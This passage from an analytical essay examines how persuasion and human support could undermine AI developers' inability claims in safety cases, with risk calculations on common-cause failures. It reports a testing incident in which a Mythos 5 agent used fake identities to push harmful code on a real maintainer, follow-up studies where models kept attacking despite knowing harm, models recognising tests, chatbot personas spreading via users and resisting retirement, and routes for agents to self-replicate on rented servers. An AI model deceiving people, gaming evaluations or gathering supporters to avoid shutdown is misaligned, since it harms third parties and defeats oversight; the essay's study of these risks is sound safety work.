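The claim that a model could not delete a company's data because a person must approve each command depends on that person paying attention. The study measured that attention for small requests in a coding tool. A request for an administrator's password is rarer and more conspicuous, so people would probably consider it more carefully, as they do with plans.

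### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents it was testing had tried to deceive people unconnected to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across 10 runs. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

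| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent examples. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which outside contributions to accept, but the maintainer refused.

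Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer about the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He then tested the code in isolation and confirmed that it was harmful.

AISI set out to measure technical skill, but the test also became partly a test of persuasion, because one route the agent tried depended on a maintainer's agreement. An agent that fails in a run like this has failed both to break in by technical means and to persuade a particular maintainer. Only the first failure supports a claim that the model lacks the technical ability. The second might not have happened with a less careful maintainer.

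In this case, getting the code accepted would not have helped the agent solve the challenge, because the agent was wrong to believe that the project would give it control of a system in the test network. But a maintainer who accepted the code would still have let harmful code into real software.

The conditions of the test probably made this behavior more likely. In some runs, AISI had given the agent the wrong instructions, which led it to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the right instructions. Willison (2026) writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which rightly puts some of the responsibility on the testers.

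We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a model would do this in ordinary use, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But permissive conditions are appropriate for testing an inability claim, because the claim is about what would happen if the model tried. Many deployed agents also have internet access. The missing filters are a bigger difference from ordinary use, although a filter designed to stop hacking might not stop a polite message to a maintainer.

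The failed attempt is only weak evidence that models cannot obtain access by deceit. Even if half of all maintainers would have accepted the code, one refusal would not be surprising. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. The discussion was also public, so Demir could join in. An employee who receives a private message might have nobody to point out the problem.

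The agents' activity began on July 25, but AISI didn't discover it until July 28, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A person who grants access by mistake may likewise be exposed for several days before withdrawing it.

AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its cyber tests and monitor them as they run. This will make the tests safer, but agents will have fewer real people to approach. To measure how persuasion affects a model's access, evaluators will have to simulate those people or recruit participants who consent.

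### The October follow-ups

Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations on October 23. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called Mythos 5's behavior severe. AISI recreated the incident in a simulation without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

During the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether better information would have stopped it, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 clarifications that stated or suggested the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included every clarification. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real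 person. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are about what the model is willing to do, not whether it can persuade anyone. But they are relevant to a developer who assumes that a model will not use deceit to get access. The developer can't confirm that assumption by asking the model whether deceiving a real person would be wrong, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer and attack anyway.

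In a larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to a target outside the task. When a model stopped before that point, the researchers analyzed its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
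|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical barriers. In one run, Mythos 5 stopped because it couldn't get an email account or an account on the site hosting the code. A user could supply either in a few minutes. If GPT-5.5 faced similar barriers, its score of zero depends on the assumption that it lacks such resources, and might rise if it had a connected email account.

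The reasons are only indicative, since they come from the models' own reasoning and often overlapped. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognizing the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The percentages count attempts in a simulation, so they do not show how often a real maintainer would agree.

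### Trust that builds after release

The agent in the July incident had to approach the maintainer as a stranger. An agent that has worked for someone for months is already known to that person and may gain access gradually, without deceiving anyone.

Suppose a user gives the invented model no accounts at first. In the second month, the user lets it read email because it has been useful for scheduling. In the fourth, it begins paying small bills. By the sixth, it manages the user's cloud account, which has a saved payment card and a verified identity. One person has now given the model most of what the developer said it lacked, without ever making a single large decision to do so. The user would probably notice a $4,000 bill, so the model might run independently for only a few weeks before losing access.

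Anthropic's figures suggest that permissions do build up like this. In June, the share of Claude Code users with rules that let it run commands without asking was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have gone from about half to three-quarters in six months. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people pay less attention as they approve more requests.

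It can be reasonable for a user to pay less attention to requests after many harmless ones. By one standard estimate, after *n* harmless requests and no harmful ones, the chance that the next request is harmful is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Suppose that checking a request takes 50 cents' worth of time and always catches a harmful one, which would otherwise cost the user $5,000. Checking is worthwhile only while the chance of harm is above one in 10,000, or for about the first 10,000 requests. At 100 requests a day, the user could reasonably stop checking after 100 working days, or about five months. The testers in Anthropic's study became careless much faster.

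But this estimate treats the next request as similar to the earlier ones. Months of sensible calendar changes are weak evidence about a request for an administrator's password, and even weaker if the model has been behaving well to gain trust, a strategy Dassanayake and colleagues describe. A model might also misuse access it gained honestly. According to AISI, the agents in July acted as they did to complete a difficult task. An agent that already had a maintainer's trust might have tried to use it for the same reason.

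Developers are in a good position to notice when an assumption about access becomes outdated. Although they can't easily find out who might send money to an escaped model, they can count how many users have connected payment accounts or turned off permission requests, then repeat their tests with the access that users actually give. They can also take back some of that access, as Claude Code's auto mode does by ignoring the broadest rules that users have written. They could also make permissions expire unless users renew them, although users who approve 97% of requests might renew permissions without much thought too.

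## Advocacy: people who act on a model's behalf

The model in the invented example needs $4,000 a month only if it has to rent its own computers. The developer pays for computers while it runs the model. People who persuade the developer to keep the model running therefore spare the model that cost without sending it any money.

Supporters can also pay to host a model themselves if its weights are public. They can post the instructions that give a chatbot a particular character, so that other people can use them. And they can argue for looser limits on what a model may do, or for legal rights. A right to own property, for example, might let a model open an account in its own name, without the fake ID that no model in RepliBench could produce.

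### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison notes that users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5.

Thousands of people protested within hours, many using the hashtag #keep4o. A day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users had it by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman called the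 sudden removal a mistake and said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o, and OpenAI confirmed this. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to switch, and that newer models now had more of the personality they wanted.

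The second wave of protest produced more posts than the first but did not change the decision. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners complained that OpenAI had broken its promise to give plenty of notice. Others disputed the usage figure, because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), follows the campaign up to October. By then the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and more than 30 people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, bringing hundreds of paper cranes. The campaigners' requests had become more modest. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. QbitAI reports that OpenAI has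 not responded. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down the last versions of GPT-4o available to software developers, although it may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after that.

The number of supporters was a poor guide to the outcome. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August after a day of complaints, but retired it in February despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. In August, OpenAI had surprised its paying customers and could satisfy many of them by restoring a menu option. By February, it had a replacement ready and few people still used the old model. The campaign did have one lasting effect, since OpenAI says users' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

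### Support that no model planned

GPT-4o could have attracted this support without having any aim of its own. Developers train chatbots partly to give replies that people like, which can make the chatbots warm and flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. People who talk to such a chatbot every day may become attached to it and object when the company takes it away.

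People also gave reasons other than attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from roughly the first week of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights, but not significantly more likely to express grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent GPT-4o's users in general.

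Others suspect that the model played a more active part. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, writes that GPT-4o "inspired" the August campaign. Lopez first thought the model had been lucky, later became less sure, and notes that future models will know the tactic can work. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. In November 2025, several lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. These are reasons to look for deliberate influence, but an unpopular product decision is enough to explain the protest.

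Anyone who assumed on August 7 that ChatGPT users would no longer have GPT-4o was wrong within a week, whether or not the model had encouraged the protest. The model's intention matters more for predicting what happens next. People who support a model without being recruited push for whatever they care about, and GPT-4o's supporters mostly wanted access to the chatbot and better treatment from OpenAI. In Wu's sample, fewer than 4% of the posts that made a specific demand asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy. A model that deliberately recruited supporters could ask them for the resource it lacked.

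### Personas that users copy and spread

Some users went further and spread their chatbot's persona to other people. A persona is a character that a model plays, shaped by its instructions and the conversation so far. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a pattern that became much more common in April 2025. A user, usually of GPT-4o, would announce that their chatbot had "awakened". Over the next few months, the user would post long texts by the chatbot about consciousness and spirals, and perhaps start a forum or website for these texts.

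Some users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restart it later. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users often moved their personas to other companies' models, and in many cases the chatbot seemed to have suggested it.

The posts were public, so this is good evidence that people copied and spread personas. It is much weaker evidence of how common this was, because Lopez went looking for such cases and had nothing to compare them with. Lopez also found only a few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot proposed a project or the user asked for one. Lopez thinks most of the behavior was probably unplanned. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that talk of parasites has so far been mainly descriptive and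 asks what it would predict.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that users may believe the personas are sentient and in trouble, and that users who believe this are choosing to help, even if they are mistaken. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also encouraged many users to feel self-important, and that a persona can harm someone whose motives are good. But Lopez agreed that some cases were unusual friendships with nothing wrong in them.

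The commenter is right that we can't predict who will spread a text without knowing what they believe about it. But both explanations have the same consequence for a resource assumption, because in either case people copied the personas and gave them computing time through their own accounts.

That computing time was easy to take away. *Persona Self-Replication Experiment* (2026) describes how OpenAI ended the 2025 wave by training its models not to support such personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who pasted their prompts into other companies' models generally got a poor copy of the persona. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before OpenAI retired it.

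Further training may produce better copies. The same *Experiment* post reports a laboratory test in which researchers used training to move one persona to a fresh copy of GPT-4o and, less successfully, to an open Llama model. The original persona could not reliably tell its own answers from the copies' answers. But it was a poor judge, because it also picked the wrong answer 78% of the time when the alternative came from ordinary GPT-4o with the same instructions.

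A persona that worked well on an open model would be harder to remove, because no single company could withdraw the model. It might also need only a few supporters to pay for its hardware. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million in 2025. If the number was similar in January 2026, the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o were about 190,000 people. If 200 of them, or about one in 950, each paid $20 a month, they would cover the example model's monthly hardware cost of $4,000.

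### Agents on rented models

An agent might also be able to copy itself without users' help and without taking any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) uses the example of OpenClaw, free software for running agents. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, while the weights of a leading model may be millions of times larger. The agent could copy its files to a new server, start the software there, and send requests to a model company like any other customer.

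This avoids the need to steal weights, and it may also be much cheaper. The agent needs only a small server, which some companies provide free, and enough money for its requests, rather than hardware that can run the model itself. If it did as little as the average iLands agent, at 23 cents a day, one supporter could easily pay for it.

The agent depends on companies that can stop serving it. eggsyntax points out that the hosting company can shut down the server, the model company can refuse its requests, and payment companies can block its money. Stopping the agent would be harder if it used an open model and ran on computers that no single company controlled. Even then, eggsyntax expects the harm to resemble that of computer viruses more than that of a leading model escaping with its weights.

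There is less evidence here than for the personas of 2025. eggsyntax was describing a threat that might soon appear, and suspected that Moltbunker, a project that promised hosting for such agents, was a cryptocurrency scam. But the technical steps were already easy for models in March 2026. A developer that claims its model could not run independently because it could not take its own weights should therefore say whether the claim covers agents on rented models, a possibility RepliBench already considers.

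### Counting supporters in a safety case

Many people support AI models for considered reasons. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally, so someone who has never used GPT-4o could reasonably conclude that companies should be careful about deleting models. Others have practical reasons. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, for example, argues that the model served as assistive technology for neurodivergent people. Lopez, who worries about manipulation, still considers advocacy for AI rights mostly honest and finds that it usually fits values the users already held.

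The campaign's request to preserve model weights is already policy at another company, Anthropic, which promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), cites that promise as a precedent. Storing weights gives a model no computing power, so a developer can grant this request without weakening a claim about what the model could do.

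A developer can't measure manipulation by counting supporters. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users would have opposed a model's retirement even if they had never used it, and that 80 oppose it after months of use. Using the model accounts for the other 30, some of whom may have just found it useful. A test of persuasion should count at most those 30, but the developer has to deal with all 80, so any assumption that the model lacks resources has to account for all 80. To estimate the 30, the developer would need a comparison group of similar people who had not used the model.

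It is also hard to set a failure level for advocacy, because no particular number of signatures will make a company change its mind.

A company that wants to retire a model could find it convenient to say that the people protesting have fallen under the model's influence. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". About 13% of the posts with specific demands objected to unfair portrayals of the model's users or their relationships with AI. Without judging anyone's motives, a safety case can assume that the model will have supporters, name the decisions they might influence, and set out the safety checks the company would complete before giving in to them.

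A model can get money or a password within minutes, but a password is easier to revoke than spent money is to recover. Advocacy can take effect almost instantly or very slowly, and its effects can be easy to reverse or permanent. Apart from the GPT-4o dates, the entries below are judgments.

| What supporters achieve | What the model gains | Speed | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer restores a retired model | Computers and users, under the developer's control | Days, for GPT-4o | Yes, OpenAI did so with 15 days' notice |
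| Users copy a persona's instructions | Computing time on users' accounts | Minutes | Partly, since companies can block the persona but the text stays online |
| Supporters host an open model | Computers outside the developer's control | Hours or days | Yes, if the host or the supporters stop |
| The developer releases the weights | Anyone with suitable hardware can run it | No release of GPT-4o after eight months of requests | No, once people have downloaded them |
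| A legislature grants property rights | Perhaps an account in its own name | Probably years | Only by changing the law again |

The slower forms of advocacy, such as petitions and legislation, are also the most visible, so a company has time to revise its safety case before the model gains anything. But it may never hear about a supporter who rents a server for an open model.

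## How one success can weaken several claims

Persuasion can bring a model money, a job, a password or supporters, and each of these weakens some inability claims more than others. To estimate the overall risk, a developer has to work out how the claims combine. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine these into a single estimate. Their example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the time the model is in use.

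Combining the probabilities is easy if the claims are independent, but one success at persuasion may weaken several of them. How much this matters depends on whether a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or only one.

### Independence and common causes

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. Rolls of two dice are independent, but damage to two houses on the same flood plain is not, because a flood that reaches one will probably reach the other. The flood is a common cause, one event that makes several supposedly separate safeguards or claims fail together.

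Nuclear engineers have studied common causes of failure for decades because power plants rely on spare equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how American researchers and regulators count past failures and calculate the share that affected more than one component at once. For motor-driven pumps in groups of two, about 1% of failures to start affected both pumps.

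Even a 1% overlap in failures makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose that two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million attempts. If both fail in 1% of the attempts where at least one fails, they fail together about 20 times in a million.

The share also depends on the cause of the failure. About 3.5% of failures with environmental causes, such as heat, vibration or debris, affected both pumps. Knowing why the first pump failed therefore helps an engineer predict whether the second will fail too. Similarly, knowing why a model passed one barrier (a step that a harmful plan must get past) helps predict whether it will pass the next. Passing because of an isolated software bug is weak evidence about the next barrier, but a person who helped the model pass the first may help it again.

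Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on records. The American database contains 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, although these events have become so rare that Ma and colleagues expect future estimates to be difficult. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, so the calculations about models below use invented probabilities.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe that happens only if all ten fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

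### When a plan must pass every barrier

Suppose the model in the main example needs three things to run outside its developer's control: a password that lets it copy its weights, an account with a cloud provider, and money for computers. The developer estimates that the model has a 0.1 chance of getting each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which equals Clymer and colleagues' example limit.

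Now add persuasion as a common cause. The model has a 0.05 chance of persuading somebody to help it, and with that help its chance of passing each barrier rises to 0.8. The developer's estimates for the individual barriers are still correct, so the overall chance at each one has to remain 0.1. The chance without help, *r*, must therefore satisfy

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × *r* = 0.1

which makes *r* about 0.063. If the barriers are otherwise independent, the chance of passing all three is

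0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.026

This risk is about 26 times the developer's figure, even though every individual estimate was right. About 99% of the risk comes from the one case in 20 in which persuasion succeeds.

The risk is higher because each success makes the next more likely. The chance that the model has help is 5% at the start. If the model passes one barrier, that chance rises to 40%, because a model with help passes much more often. Its chance of passing the second barrier is therefore 36% rather than 10%. If it passes the second too, its chance of passing the third is 72%.

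The chance of passing all three barriers can't be more than 0.1, however closely persuasion links them, because the model can't pass all three more often than it passes any one. The chance would be exactly 0.1 if the model always passed either all three or none. A developer who knows only the individual estimates, and suspects that a model that passes one barrier is more likely to pass the others, can therefore only say that the risk is between 0.001 and 0.1.

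A weaker or rarer common cause has a much smaller effect. If help raised the chance of passing each barrier to only 0.3, the chance of passing all three would be about 0.002, twice the figure for independent barriers. If help were as useful as before but the model found it only one time in 200, the chance of passing all three would be about 0.0035.

Adding barriers reduces the risk much less than it would if they were independent. With ten barriers like these and the original common cause, the model would pass them all about one time in 190, rather than one time in 10 billion.

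### When any one threat is enough

A safety case usually needs all of its separate claims to be true, because a catastrophe requires only one of them to be false. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not carry out a cyberattack, help build a novel weapon, run itself independently or steal another model's weights.

Suppose the developer tests the model with fixed resources and puts the probability of each of four threats at 0.01. If the threats are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.039.

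Persuasion again succeeds with probability 0.05, and when it does, the probability of each threat rises to 0.2. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. Combining the cases with and without persuasion gives

0.95 × 0.039 + 0.05 × 0.59 ≈ 0.067

The total has risen from 0.039 to 0.067 because the developer's individual estimates were too low, not because it assumed independence. Those estimates described a model that persuades nobody. The correct figure for each threat is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195. With this figure and the assumption of independence, the developer would get 0.076, which is slightly too high. The common cause makes the threats more likely to happen together, so there are fewer cases in which at least one happens.

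| | All three barriers | Any of four threats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate for each | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Correct figure for each, allowing for persuasion | 0.1 | 0.0195 |
| Developer's total, assuming independence | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| Total from the correct figures, assuming independence | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| Total with persuasion as a common cause | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| Highest total that the correct figures allow | 0.1 | 0.078 |

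The last figure in the table is the sum of the four correct probabilities. The chance of at least one threat can't exceed that sum, however the threats are related, so a developer who has corrected the individual estimates can add them to get a cautious total without studying the common cause. This shortcut doesn't work for the barriers, because their individual estimates were correct from the start.

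*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of addition to part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. That part has seven components, all of which must hold, so a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole. Multiplying the confidences instead of adding the doubts gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues note that some components are not fully independent, because the same budget, team and research may support several of them. If that makes the components likely to fail together, the overall doubt would be lower than either method gives.

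But threats that tend to happen together can do more damage. In the invented example, the chance that two or more happen is about 0.0096, more than four times what it would be if the threats were independent. A company that could contain an escaped model might fail to do so during a major cyberattack.

The example also exaggerates the effect of persuasion on some claims, such as the one about novel weapons. If persuasion affected only two of the four threats, the total would be 0.056 rather than 0.067.

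A real safety case will often contain both structures, since each threat has its own barriers. Suppose there are four threats with three barriers each, and the numbers are the same as in the first calculation. The total is about 0.004 if the barriers are independent, but 0.048, or 12 times higher, if persuasion is a common cause of success at all 12. The developer's main mistake is multiplying the barrier probabilities within each claim, so checking only how the claims affect one another would miss it.

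### When two arguments share a doubt

Common causes can also affect the evidence for a claim. A developer might support one claim with two different arguments, hoping one will hold if the other is wrong. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood connect this approach to the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second argument increases confidence in a claim. In their example, engineers claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One argument is that the system has passed thousands of tests without a failure. The other is a formal verification, a check that the system meets its written specification.

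The tests depend on an "oracle" that decides whether each result was correct, and the verification depends on the specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may well be wrong too, so the two arguments can fail together.

In one of their calculations, there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is correct in all of those cases, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.00022. If the oracle is wrong in all of them, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as high. In a less extreme example, each argument alone leaves a doubt of about 0.12. Together they leave a doubt of 0.045, which is higher than the 0.0144 given by multiplying the two doubts.

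An inability claim could have the same weakness. A developer might cite both the model's failure at a proxy task and experts' opinion that the full plan would be too difficult. If both arguments rest on the assumption that nobody will help the model, one helper could make them both wrong.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument can reduce confidence in a claim even when its result is favorable. In one example, successful tests alone give 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7%. Equipment is different, because when either of two components is enough to keep a system working, the pair is always at least as reliable as the better component.

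This can happen because a good result may also be a sign of a bad test. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification, so a pass makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. Their example required some implausible starting beliefs, and they do not know whether real experts' beliefs would have the same effect.

If a model in a persuasion test asks 10,000 simulated people for money and they all refuse, the model may be unpersuasive, or the evaluators may have simulated people who would refuse anyone. If the evaluators use the same simulated people to support several claims, a flaw in the simulation weakens all of those claims.

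### What makes success carry over

The calculation with three barriers assumes that the same help is useful at all of them. Suppose instead that each barrier requires a different person, and that persuading one doesn't make the next any more likely to agree. Persuasion can still help the model at each barrier, but the model needs a new success every time. The overall chance of passing each barrier is still 0.1, but the barriers are independent again, so the chance of passing all three returns to 0.001.

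Even a little carry-over raises this figure. If success has a one in ten chance of carrying over to every barrier, and otherwise carries over to none, the model passes all three with probability 0.0035. If success always carries over between two of the barriers but never to the third, the probability is 0.0036. The main example may be closer to the second case, because money can pay for computers and perhaps for somebody to open an account, but often can't buy a password.

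Gaining money can weaken several inability claims because an agent can exchange it for many other resources. Qu and colleagues describe a scheme in which an agent that earns more than it costs to run spends the surplus on servers for new copies. The group survives if it starts copies faster than others can shut them down. Until the group can do that, the agent depends on one host or one account that required an identity check, and closing that account can stop the agent no matter how much money it has.

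Money also runs out, whereas the model can use the same password or recommendation many times. A $4,500 donation would cover a month of the example model's computers or the $1,020 that the wary worker wanted for opening a cloud account, but not both. So a donation large enough to overcome either barrier alone may still be too small for the whole plan.

Reputation carries over when people rely on one another's judgment. An agent that has worked well for one manager may get permission more easily from another, especially if the first recommends it. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to create this kind of support by inventing several people who agreed with one another. But a good reputation inside a company is little use at a bank, which requires proof of identity.

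One warning to all staff could also destroy a model's reputation everywhere and make every later request fail, so an early success that attracts attention may reduce the model's chances. If there is a 50% chance after each of the first two barriers that someone notices and stops the plan, the chance of passing all three falls from 0.026 to about 0.0065.

A model that is good at persuasion can use the same skill on people who have never met each other. One success can weaken several claims in this way only if a model that is good at one kind of request is also good at others. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, success at changing opinions did not clearly carry over to getting signatures, which is a reason for caution. A model that is good at raising donations may not be good at getting passwords.

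A developer can measure skill before release, which changes the calculation. Suppose the 5% chance of successful persuasion reflects a 5% chance that the model is very persuasive. If good tests rule this out, the chance at each barrier is 0.063 and the chance of passing all three is only 0.00025. If they confirm it, the figures are 0.8 and 0.51. In both cases the developer can multiply the chances at the three barriers, because it no longer has to average over two possible levels of skill. But the developer can't learn from tests before release whether the model will later meet one unusually generous person.

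### Using one ability to gain others

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with a few narrow skills might use them to develop others, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one chapter. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills.

The chapter lists six especially important abilities, which Bostrom calls superpowers. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control and gain support, hacking to steal hardware and money, and economic productivity to earn money. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning toward distant goals, and developing new technology. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that an AI could become more intelligent by persuading human AI researchers to help it.

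*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, explains a related distinction between direct and indirect reach. Bostrom describes several forms of superintelligence that differ in direct reach because each is better at some tasks than at others. They have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others.

A proxy task with fixed resources measures something like a model's direct reach, but an inability claim also has to cover the model's indirect reach.

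Bostrom's argument concerns much stronger abilities than those in the calculations above. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A model with a one in 20 chance of finding a helper falls far short of that. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for ways one ability could lead to another, but weak evidence that current models could complete the process.

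The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom attributes humans' power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, but Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a person is to a mouse.

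This objection applies less to persuasion than to most abilities, because a persuasive model can use power that people already have. A model that persuades an administrator to let it into a network doesn't need to know how to break in. But it gets only what that administrator can give, which may be access to one company's network and no money.

People may also try to stop a model that succeeds. Another participant in the discussion argued that if a trading AI became too dominant, the world would close the stock markets. That is a good objection to plans that require enormous, visible gains, but nobody would close a market because of gains of $4,000 a month.

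### General capability as a rival explanation

A model may be persuasive because it is good at many things. In that case, its general capability could weaken several claims at once, even if the model never persuaded anyone.

Dung and Mai give this explanation some support. They examine seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended, and seven conditions under which those techniques might fail. They think one of these conditions, an extreme or sudden increase in capability, could defeat most of the techniques. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it concerns whether models are safe rather than whether they are incapable. But a sudden increase in capability could also make several inability claims false.

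We can't tell from the calculations which explanation is right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is much more capable than its tests showed, perhaps because the evaluators failed to bring out its abilities. Suppose also that such a model would pass each barrier with probability 0.8. The chance of passing all three is again 0.026, even without persuasion.

If the evaluators underestimated the model's technical ability, better tests of each ability should reveal the mistake. But if the model persuades people to help it, even a perfect technical test could miss the risk. Keeping the model away from people would reduce that risk, but would do much less to stop a model that could break into a network by itself.

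Some evidence suggests that fundraising success and general capability are at least partly separate. Truth Terminal raised far more money than the much more capable agents in the 2026 AI Village. In the political experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training computation increased persuasiveness less than the developer's post-training did.

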